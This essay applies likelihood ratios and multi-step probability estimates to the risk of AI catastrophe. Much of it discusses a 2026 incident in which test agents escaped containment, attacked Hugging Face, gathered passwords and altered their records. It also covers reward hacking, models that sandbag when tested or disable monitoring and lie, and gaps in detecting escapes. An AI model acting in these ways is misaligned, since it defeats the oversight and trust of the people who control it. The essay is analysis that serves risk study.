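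Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists, treated neglect of basic security as the immediate lesson, and training that leads agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions as the graver one. The panel distinguished this second problem from ordinary incompetence in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A more capable system makes fewer random errors, but if it has the wrong goal, its greater ability helps it pursue that goal.

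Some evidence suggests that the goal came from training. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and contact other agents became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reported that Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors examined the scoring. An agent that admitted failure got the same mark as one caught cheating. If success scores 1 and both kinds of failure score 0, an agent with a 1% chance of cheating successfully would average 0.01 by cheating and 0 by admitting failure. A penalty of only 0.1 for getting caught would make honesty the better choice, because cheating would then average 0.01 − 0.099 = −0.089. Anthropic tested a related fear by repeatedly rewarding a model for shortcuts. The model became more willing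 to break rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

Suppose that by the end of 2026, agents at a leading AI company break out of a test and attack another company without anyone telling them to. Eva reads this as a sign of dangerous aims. She thinks it had a 60% chance of happening if humanity is on course to fail and a 20% chance if it isn't, because developers who were going to succeed would probably have trained the behavior away by then. Her likelihood ratio is 3, which raises a 5% prior probability of failure to about 14%. Frank blames poor security, which he expects from hurried companies in either case, so he chooses 50% and 45%. His ratio is about 1.1, which raises the same prior to only about 5.5%.

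Eva and Frank nearly agree about the first number, and if she adopted his 50%, her ratio would still be 2.5. They disagree mainly about the second, which is how often such things happen in a world that turns out well. If she adopted his 45% for that, her ratio would fall to about 1.3. Frank can point to aviation and other industries that had many accidents before they became safe. But his explanation is less comforting than he thinks, because Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people will keep control relies on measures such as restricted access and automatic shut-offs, and a leading company failed to apply them properly to a highly capable model. Such carelessness is one way of failing to manage AI. A ratio of about 2, which would raise a 5% probability to 9.5%, seems easier to defend than either Eva's or Frank's.

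The incident is also relevant to the argument about instrumental convergence. The agents gathered passwords and administrator rights because these helped with an unrelated aim, and they did so in real systems, so such behaviour is not limited to toy experiments. They showed no sign of seeking power over people. The incident should therefore have changed very little in the views of someone who already believed that agents will seek access when it helps them, but doubted that they would seek to disempower humanity.

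Better evidence could reduce the disagreement between Eva and Frank. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders would need to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff, search the training data, and conduct trials that remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The July investigators could do few of these things. They couldn't run the model that was mainly responsible, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

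### What AI systems can do

The damage that badly motivated agents could do depends on their abilities. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".

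One reason was that AI agents still struggled with long tasks. They could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, but on longer tasks they lost track of their progress and often couldn't get round unexpected obstacles. They also couldn't reliably copy themselves onto new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks for renting them. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated monitoring and then lied about it. Outside such set-ups, they did this inconsistently and usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

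Part of that judgement was out of date five months later, when agents kept a project going for days, found ways round obstacles and passed work on when their own runs ended. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. So a correct description of what one agent can do may badly understate what a thousand can do together. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, its members sometimes blocked one another's work, and none of them discovered that the simplest form of cheating would have worked.

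The same February report included self-copying test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two models that were already old when it came out. By the time people read a review like this, companies are running stronger systems than the ones it describes.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in September that "all three" conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system. His statement is compatible with February's judgement because the panel used a looser definition, under which humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The agents met that definition for several days, but they did not meet the stricter one, because Hugging Face cut off their access and OpenAI ended their runs. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control,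 but it warned against treating that uncertainty as proof that people will stay in charge. Bengio helped to lead both groups, so their conclusions are not two independent observations.

The finding that AI was too weak in February to escape control for good should barely change anyone's view. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, since hardly anyone claimed otherwise. Rapid improvement matters more, but mainly to people whose doubts rest on AI's limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor have other grounds for doubt.

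A less dramatic finding may matter more because it reduces the value of good test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, and that some have scored lower than usual on tests of ability when told that a high score would restrict their use. In February Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that a number of such concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". If a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, the safe model is 4.75 times as likely to pass. If the dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 80% of the time, the safe model is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass.

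### How people responded

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July incident. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over the software tool and took the tool offline. It repaired the faults it knew about and resumed testing two days later. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarms led the company to investigate.

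These missed warnings are part of the same event. Anyone who already gave the incident a high ratio because OpenAI handled it badly would count the same evidence twice by multiplying by a second ratio.

The response afterwards was much stronger. OpenAI disclosed its part, locked away the research model, delayed training runs and invited outside investigators. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the first pause in training its latest models for release lasted two weeks. At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems, and by mid-October it had also suspended training of its most advanced systems, according to Financiarul.

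Shelving a product costs a company money, so it is better evidence of a willingness to correct mistakes than a promise would be. Anyone who expected companies to press on whatever happened has been wrong so far. Suppose the chance of such steps is 80% if humanity keeps control of AI and 60% if it doesn't, because frightened companies would still act for a while. Multiplying Eva's odds by 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, would lower her estimate from 14% to about 11%. These numbers are guesses, but the direction seems right.

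But OpenAI took these steps after its agents had done the damage, and it can reverse them. It also set the limits of the outside investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. One commenter on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the board that investigates American air crashes, by law if necessary.

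On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could sign it with little sacrifice whether or not humanity will manage advanced AI, so the signatures have a likelihood ratio close to 1. That would change if an auditor told a company to stop something and the company obeyed. A week earlier, 22 countries had declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The declaration also pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body, and creating that body would be far better evidence than the declaration.

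Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to defend against the attack, so it turned to Chinese ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance to share defensive tools.

It is harder to know whether the repairs have worked. Financiarul, citing a Fortune report, counts more than 100 incidents in which agents from major laboratories left the environments meant to contain them. In December, Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that companies had quickly locked their systems down but that their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up. If she is right, a few months without reported escapes are weak evidence of safety, because companies can't report escapes they don't detect.

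### The catastrophes that have not happened

People often cite humanity's survival of every danger so far as evidence that it will survive the next one. Nuclear war is the best test of this argument, because nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years and no country has used one in war since 1945.

Statisticians use the rule of three for such records. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest chance per trial that fits the record reasonably well is about 3/*n*, where "reasonably well" means that a run this long without the event would still have had a 5% chance. For a yearly risk *p*, the chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 80 years, the limit is 3/80, or just under 4% a year.

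| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

80 years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but we can't infer from them whether a nuclear war in the next century is unlikely or nearly certain. Such a run is only about twice as likely under a 0.1% yearly risk as under a 1% risk. The calculation also assumes a constant yearly risk, but the risk surely changed between the Cuban missile crisis and the 1990s.

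Near misses provide evidence that a count of wars leaves out. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Each near miss shows both that a war could have started and that something prevented it. If there had been ten equally dangerous near misses and no war, the chance that the next one would lead to war could still be as high as about 26%, by the same 5% standard (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The risk will seem too high or too low to someone who counts only the alarms or only the escapes. The July break-in should also be read as both an alarm and an escape.

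For superintelligence, the record is weaker still, because nobody has lived alongside one. Only years in which AI could do a large part of AI research count as trials of an intelligence explosion, and there have been very few. Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that 60 years without the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described "demands a Bayesian update" against a catastrophe in the near term. If all 60 years were trials, the rule of three would limit the chance to about 5% a year, but a computer of 1965 could not have redesigned itself under any theory. Even a long delay would be evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, and almost none about what would follow.

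Years of ordinary use are good evidence against the old fear that any fairly capable AI would be likely to turn on its users. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, so somebody would have noticed by now if this were true. But few of the researchers who worry about AI today hold that fear.

Some writers think we can learn even less from survival than the arithmetic suggests. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can look back on their own species' extinction, so disasters that could end a species will look rarer in its history than they are. The strongest version of the argument gives a clean record a likelihood ratio of 1, because every observer will see one however high the risk.

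Survival can still be evidence that the risk is lower, even though no one could have observed the alternative. If 1,000 planets each have a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and another 1,000 each have a 1% chance, about 923 of the safer planets and 448 of the others will still have inhabitants after 80 years. A survivor who doesn't know which kind she lives on should think there is a 67% chance that it's the safer kind, up from 50% at the start.

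The difficult case is when all 2,000 planets face the same risk and nobody knows whether it is 0.1% or 1%. Survivors see a clean record either way. People who accept the shadow conclude that survivors can learn nothing about the risk from that record. Critics answer that any given person was about twice as likely to be alive if the risk was low, so the ratio is still about 2. The two sides disagree about whether a person may treat her own existence as evidence, which no experiment can settle.

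Little in the AI debate depends on the answer. The RAND team found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so people could have observed one and the ordinary calculation applies. Superintelligence has never been tried, so there is no track record for an anthropic shadow to bias.

### Claims that evidence could refute

If neither a quiet past nor a friendly chatbot is strong evidence of safety, a sceptic may fairly ask what would be. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory about superintelligence deserves belief only if it also makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they note that millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training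 never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a coworker who brings biscuits to the office of trying to poison people.

They also attack the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. An online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists cases of AI systems that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming, flattered users or praised Hitler, and treats these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues point out that humans do all of these things. The word "alien" is loose enough to fit almost any bad behaviour after the fact. And if cheating by today's models supports Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, years of honest behaviour must weaken it.

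One reader replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical, and that demanding experiments misses the point. A system too weak to deceive its trainers will not deceive them, so its honesty is little evidence of how a stronger system would behave. This explains why some evidence must come late, but logic can only show that a danger follows from its premises. It cannot establish premises about the world, such as "training will produce goals that conflict with ours." Another reader objected that an AI's aims need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. This reply is better because it does not depend on the part of the theory that Barnett and colleagues refute most easily.

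El Louadi argues the opposite side, but his standard also makes his claim hard to disprove. He says no AI has shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous" self-improvement, and he counts an improvement as human-driven if people chose the objective or designed the surrounding software. By that test, even a company where AI did nearly all the research under human instructions would not count as evidence against him. Evidence that did count might not appear until people had no useful part left to play, which would be too late for it to serve as a warning.

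The table lists observations that should move a fair judge. She should write down her ratios before the results come in.

| Question | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents still break rules once developers penalise cheating and give them an honest way to give up? | They continue, or they hide it better | The behaviour nearly disappears and does not return in more capable models |
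| Whom do agents deceive? | The people who supervise them | Only automated scorers, and less often over time |
| Can researchers remove the cause? | The behaviour survives when they take out the suspect training data | It disappears when they do |
| Are agents running in secret inside an AI company? | Someone finds them after weeks of activity | Independent searches that can catch planted examples find none |
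| Who stops dangerous work? | Companies resume before outside reviewers are satisfied | An auditor or regulator halts a run and the company obeys |
| How does AI research speed up? | AI builds more capable successors faster than people can follow | People have time to test each generation before the next |

The planted examples in the fourth row make a negative result meaningful. If a search team finds nine of the ten hidden programs its colleagues planted, and no others, that is some evidence that there are no real ones. Finding no real ones would be very weak evidence if the team had never shown it could find hidden programs.

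### How earlier predictions have fared

Recent events bear on some sceptics' claims about AI's limits. In November 2025 El Louadi called current models "narrow" and wrote that nobody had observed strategic awareness in them. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had documented models that recognise tests, and by July agents were planning around a scorer they had never seen, dividing up the work and recruiting helpers. El Louadi also wrote that the rate of catastrophic failures had fallen by orders of magnitude every year. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against assuming that this trend will hold for agents with greater freedom.

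One of his graphs shows annual spending on AI rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He reads this as diminishing returns, but scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains were bound to shrink as models approached the top. The graph would look much the same whether AI progress was slowing down or speeding up.

Barnett and colleagues did better, writing eight months before the break-in that the most plausible future risks had precedents in existing systems. They named reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well, and the July incident was reward hacking on a very large scale. They were also confident that developers would make AI safer by finding problems and patching them. That has worked for chatbots, but OpenAI says the reward hacks it sees have become more complex as its models have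 become more capable.

Worried researchers have a mixed record too. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers could train them to be friendly. This matters because how easily friendly behaviour can be trained is close to the centre of their argument. Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, underestimated the danger. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she got wrong before she saw the transcripts, including the number of agents, their goals and their efforts to alter their own records.

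She concluded that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. This figure describes how far the behaviour had progressed, not the probability of a takeover. The remaining steps may be harder than the first ones. In her account, agents would have to run secretly inside an AI company, recruit later models, gain control of the company's research and wait until governments depended on it. Commenters on her essay asked how agents would get from there to armed force, and why OpenAI had not disconnected the test machines from the internet.

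*AI 2027* is hard to score yet because it gives agents until spring 2027 to surpass people at virtually every task. Some of its general picture has come true, since agents inside a leading company worked together towards an aim nobody had given them. But in its disastrous ending people ignore the warnings, whereas in 2026 the company published them, paused and shelved a product. If the agents' behaviour counts in the scenario's favour, that response counts partly against it, or is at least a move towards its happier ending.

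Two newer forecasts include dates. At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. In September, Dario Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's, but more capable, "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a network of hijacked computers, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported. Both forecasts are about what agents could do, so neither would be refuted if no such event happened in 2027. Trials on a sealed copy of a company's network could test Cotra's claim, and if agents failed them in March 2027, she should lower her estimate.

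Fear of AI has already caused one false alarm. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation authority. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the industry suspected superintelligence was responsible, although Mullin was 98% sure that nobody had attacked the systems. Investigators traced one failure to a router installation, and the companies blamed two others on a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Large computer systems fail regularly whether or not AI is dangerous, so the outages should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk from AI.

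## Building a probability from the argument

Likelihood ratios such as Eva's and Frank's can only adjust an existing probability. One way to get a starting probability is to break the argument for catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. The result depends heavily on how a person divides up the argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each of his six premises about a takeover by misaligned AI. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

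| By 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI systems that plan are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
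| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is his estimate of about 5%. The last column also gives about a 14% chance that misaligned AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, a claim that is easier to check than the final one.

Premises 3 and 5 have the lowest figures. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the conditions it will actually meet, and he was much less sure how hard that would be to build. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from everyone losing power.

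A reader who raises both of these figures from 40% to 80% gets 20.6%, while one who lowers both to 10% gets 0.3%. Their answers differ by a factor of 64, even though they agree about the other four premises. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

News about AI progress mostly affects the first two premises. Treating both as certain gives a total of 9.9% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Faster progress can therefore push the total above 10% only if it also makes a later premise more likely, for example by leaving people less time to correct mistakes.

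In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He did not update the six published figures, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to think more likely. But even if the first two were certain, the total would be only 9.9%, so he probably thought at least one of the other four was more likely than before.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the calculation round and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

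- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four ways fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ways have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 6.25% (0.5⁴). At 90% each, it is about 66% (0.9⁴), and at 10% each, it is one in 10,000. Someone who mainly trusts alignment might put the chances of failure at 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which gives 21.6%.

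Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk estimate of at least 5% is hard to avoid. If you give the two plateaus together an 80% chance, there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Your risk estimate is then below 5% only if you are more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work in that case (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05).

These figures measure a different risk from Carlsmith's. He estimated the risk by 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. They count near-extinction as destruction, but not a world in which AI holds political power and leaves people free in their private lives. That world would be one of permanent disempowerment if people could never take the power back, so their totals leave out part of the risk of existential catastrophe.

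They also say that their framing puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. This is partly fair, because a very low figure is an estimate too. If humanity had four equally reliable ways to survive, each would need about an 82% chance of working, even after the earlier ones had failed, to bring the risk down to 0.1%. A sceptic who gives such a low figure should be able to say which ways she trusts that much.

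But we can't learn how likely an event is by deciding who has the burden of proof. A person who can't explain how humanity will survive the next thousand years has shown only that she can't foresee it. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than happened. Anyone asked in 1950 to list the ways of surviving the nuclear age could have found a serious weakness in each. Demanding a complete story of the catastrophe from believers is unfair for the same reason, so each side should have to fill in all the numbers.

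The labels can also mislead. "Alignment" here covers any goals that lead AIs to spare people, even if developers failed to instil the goals they wanted. It therefore includes the slight concern for humans that Ryan Greenblatt thinks likely. A reader who takes the word to mean only that researchers solve the alignment problem will set its probability too low. Humanity could also survive in other ways, such as through a lasting stalemate between rival misaligned AIs. Cappelen and colleagues treat a stalemate as a special case of oversight, but they also suggest adding a category for other survival stories. If that fifth category had a 30% chance of working after the other four had failed, the 66% would fall to 46%.

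### Steps that depend on one another

Both calculations multiply conditional figures, which is correct. The common mistake is to estimate each step as though nothing had happened before it.

Suppose humanity is equally likely to turn out careful or careless. In a careful world, each of four safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, and in a careless world each has a 90% chance. Since nobody knows which world this is, each safeguard considered alone has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying four of these gives 6.25%, but the true figure is more than five times as high:

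½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%

If the first safeguard fails, the world is probably careless, so the chance that the second will fail rises from 50% to 82%. If each earlier safeguard has failed, the chance is 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the correct chance that all four fail, 33%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake so often that they should avoid multiplying stages altogether. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

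Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and he blames three habits. People don't adjust their estimate for each stage enough when they assume that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that the result could come about in other ways. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look improbable. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to say 90%, even when 90% is right.

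Carlsmith's third premise shows how much this last habit could matter. If someone split it into three parts and cautiously gave each 60%, the premise would fall from 40% to 21.6%, and the total from 5.1% to 2.8%, without any new evidence about AI. Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He recognises that the check is weak, because he already knew the first answer and tried to keep the two versions consistent.

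Silver's forecast is also weaker evidence than it looks. An event with a 2% chance should happen about once in 50 tries, and Yudkowsky chose the example after the forecast had begun to fail. Even the encyclopedia-style entry *multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver's low figure might have been reasonable in August 2015. It places the mistake in the 50% estimates for the last two stages, since a candidate who had passed the first four was probably much stronger than Silver had thought.

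Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used many stages to estimate the chance that cryonics will work and doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method because it makes people think through each step and helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work, so he wasn't adding stages to reach an answer he liked. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters used such breakdowns all the time. Yudkowsky has identified real errors, but he hasn't shown that people who avoid the method do better.

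The dispute returned when Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them. If it doesn't, he gave more sophisticated methods another 70%. If those fail too, he thought there was a 60% chance that people would shut the AI down after a near miss, and finally a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is:

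0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He doesn't find this reassuring. He calls a risk of that size insane and wants the world to do much more about it.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate reflects all three habits Yudkowsky describes. Bulldog had already answered this objection, saying that he was explicitly assuming the earlier safeguards had failed and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

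That is the right procedure, but his figures barely change from one step to the next. If ordinary training has failed to align AI, alignment is harder than he expected, yet he gives the other methods the same 70% chance. He could reply that researchers would work much harder after a visible failure. Still, lowering that 70% to 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, would triple his total to 7.8%. His 60% for a shutdown looks high after the break-in at Hugging Face, a mild near miss that led to pauses and a voluntary accord, far less than the worldwide ban he had in mind.

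Multiplying stages can exaggerate danger too. Harms describes someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds modest. This implies a 63% chance of destruction over the century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which the person probably didn't intend.

Cappelen and colleagues use a version of this reasoning when they argue that small failures of oversight will add up over thousands of years. A sceptic can answer that a century of successful oversight would be evidence that oversight works, so the estimated risk for the next century should fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI will keep gaining abilities that the old oversight methods never had to handle. If AI stopped improving, the sceptic would have the better argument.

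### Adding the other routes

Bulldog's 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. According to Harms, Bulldog put the risk from misuse separately at 8%, so by his own figures the total risk from AI could be about 10%. Carlsmith also deliberately left misuse out of his 5%, along with any catastrophe in which AI doesn't seek power. He called the figure a lower bound even for takeovers by misaligned AI, because a laboratory might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

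Engineers use fault trees to track several routes to a disaster at once, starting with the disaster and working back to its causes. Where a disaster needs every cause on a branch, you multiply their conditional probabilities. Where any one cause is enough, you work out the chance that none happens and subtract it from 1. In the tree below, the takeover figures are Carlsmith's, with some premises combined, and the figures for the other two branches are invented.

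- Existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 (any one route is enough): about 12%
  - Takeover by misaligned AI (needs every step): 5.1%
    - People can build powerful planning systems and have strong incentives to: 52%
    - Aligned ones are much harder to build: 40%
    - Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%
    - This grows into a permanent loss of power that is an existential catastrophe: 38%
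  - Deliberate misuse (needs both steps): 3%
    - Someone who wants to do irreversible harm obtains an AI capable of it: 30%
    - Every defence fails and humanity never recovers: 10%
  - Gradual disempowerment (needs both steps): 4%
    - AI replaces people across most of the economy: 50%
    - People lose their influence and never regain it: 8%

If the three routes are independent, the total is 1 − (0.949 × 0.97 × 0.96), or about 12%. But careless governments would make all three more likely, so the routes would tend to occur together, which lowers the total because a future with two catastrophes counts only once. At the extreme, if misuse and gradual disempowerment happened only in futures that also had a takeover, the total would be 5.1%. Links between routes therefore have the opposite effect to links between the steps of one route, which make catastrophe more likely than simple multiplication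 suggests.

A single step can also happen in more than one way. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks a fast AI catastrophe into six conditions. One is that a superintelligent system has the knowledge it needs, either from the start or because it discovers it quickly. If the system has a 20% chance of knowing enough at the start, and otherwise a 30% chance of finding out quickly, the condition has a 44% chance of being met (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), rather than the 30% someone would estimate by considering only discovery.

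Luuk himself doubts that discovery in the physical world would be quick, because greater intelligence helps a system choose better experiments but doesn't make each experiment run faster. If he is right, the branch that depends on quick physical discovery becomes much less likely. A system that already knew enough, or could do all its damage through software, would still be dangerous. Luuk's argument also covers only catastrophes that unfold within about two weeks, so if one of its steps is false, that isn't evidence against a slower catastrophe.

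### When the argument itself is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance that it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating a black hole or turning ordinary matter into a hypothetical substance called strange matter. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists calculated that the risk from strange matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a flaw somewhere was about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the physicists' estimate of the risk.

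The argument was flawed because it relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion.

The figures for a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider, were more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking in Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to leading journals. In 1954 an American nuclear test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the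 predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left one of the reactions out of their model.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone who gives each of the four ways to survive a 5% to 25% chance, and report a risk of destruction of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴); 24% is the result for five ways. This small error doesn't affect their conclusion, but it shows how easy it is to make a mistake in a short calculation.

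Now suppose an AI company argues that its new system has only a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. You are 99% sure the argument is sound, and you would put the risk at 5% if it weren't:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05%

The risk is 500 times what the company claims, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. A second, equally reliable argument would reduce the risk to about six in a million if the two arguments' failures were independent.

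The same correction applies to arguments for doom. Suppose someone argues that catastrophe is 95% likely. You think there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and you would put the risk at 2% if it weren't:

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 ≈ 21%

So a person can think the case for doom is probably wrong and still conclude that the risk is large, and someone impressed by a 95% figure should usually settle on a much lower estimate.

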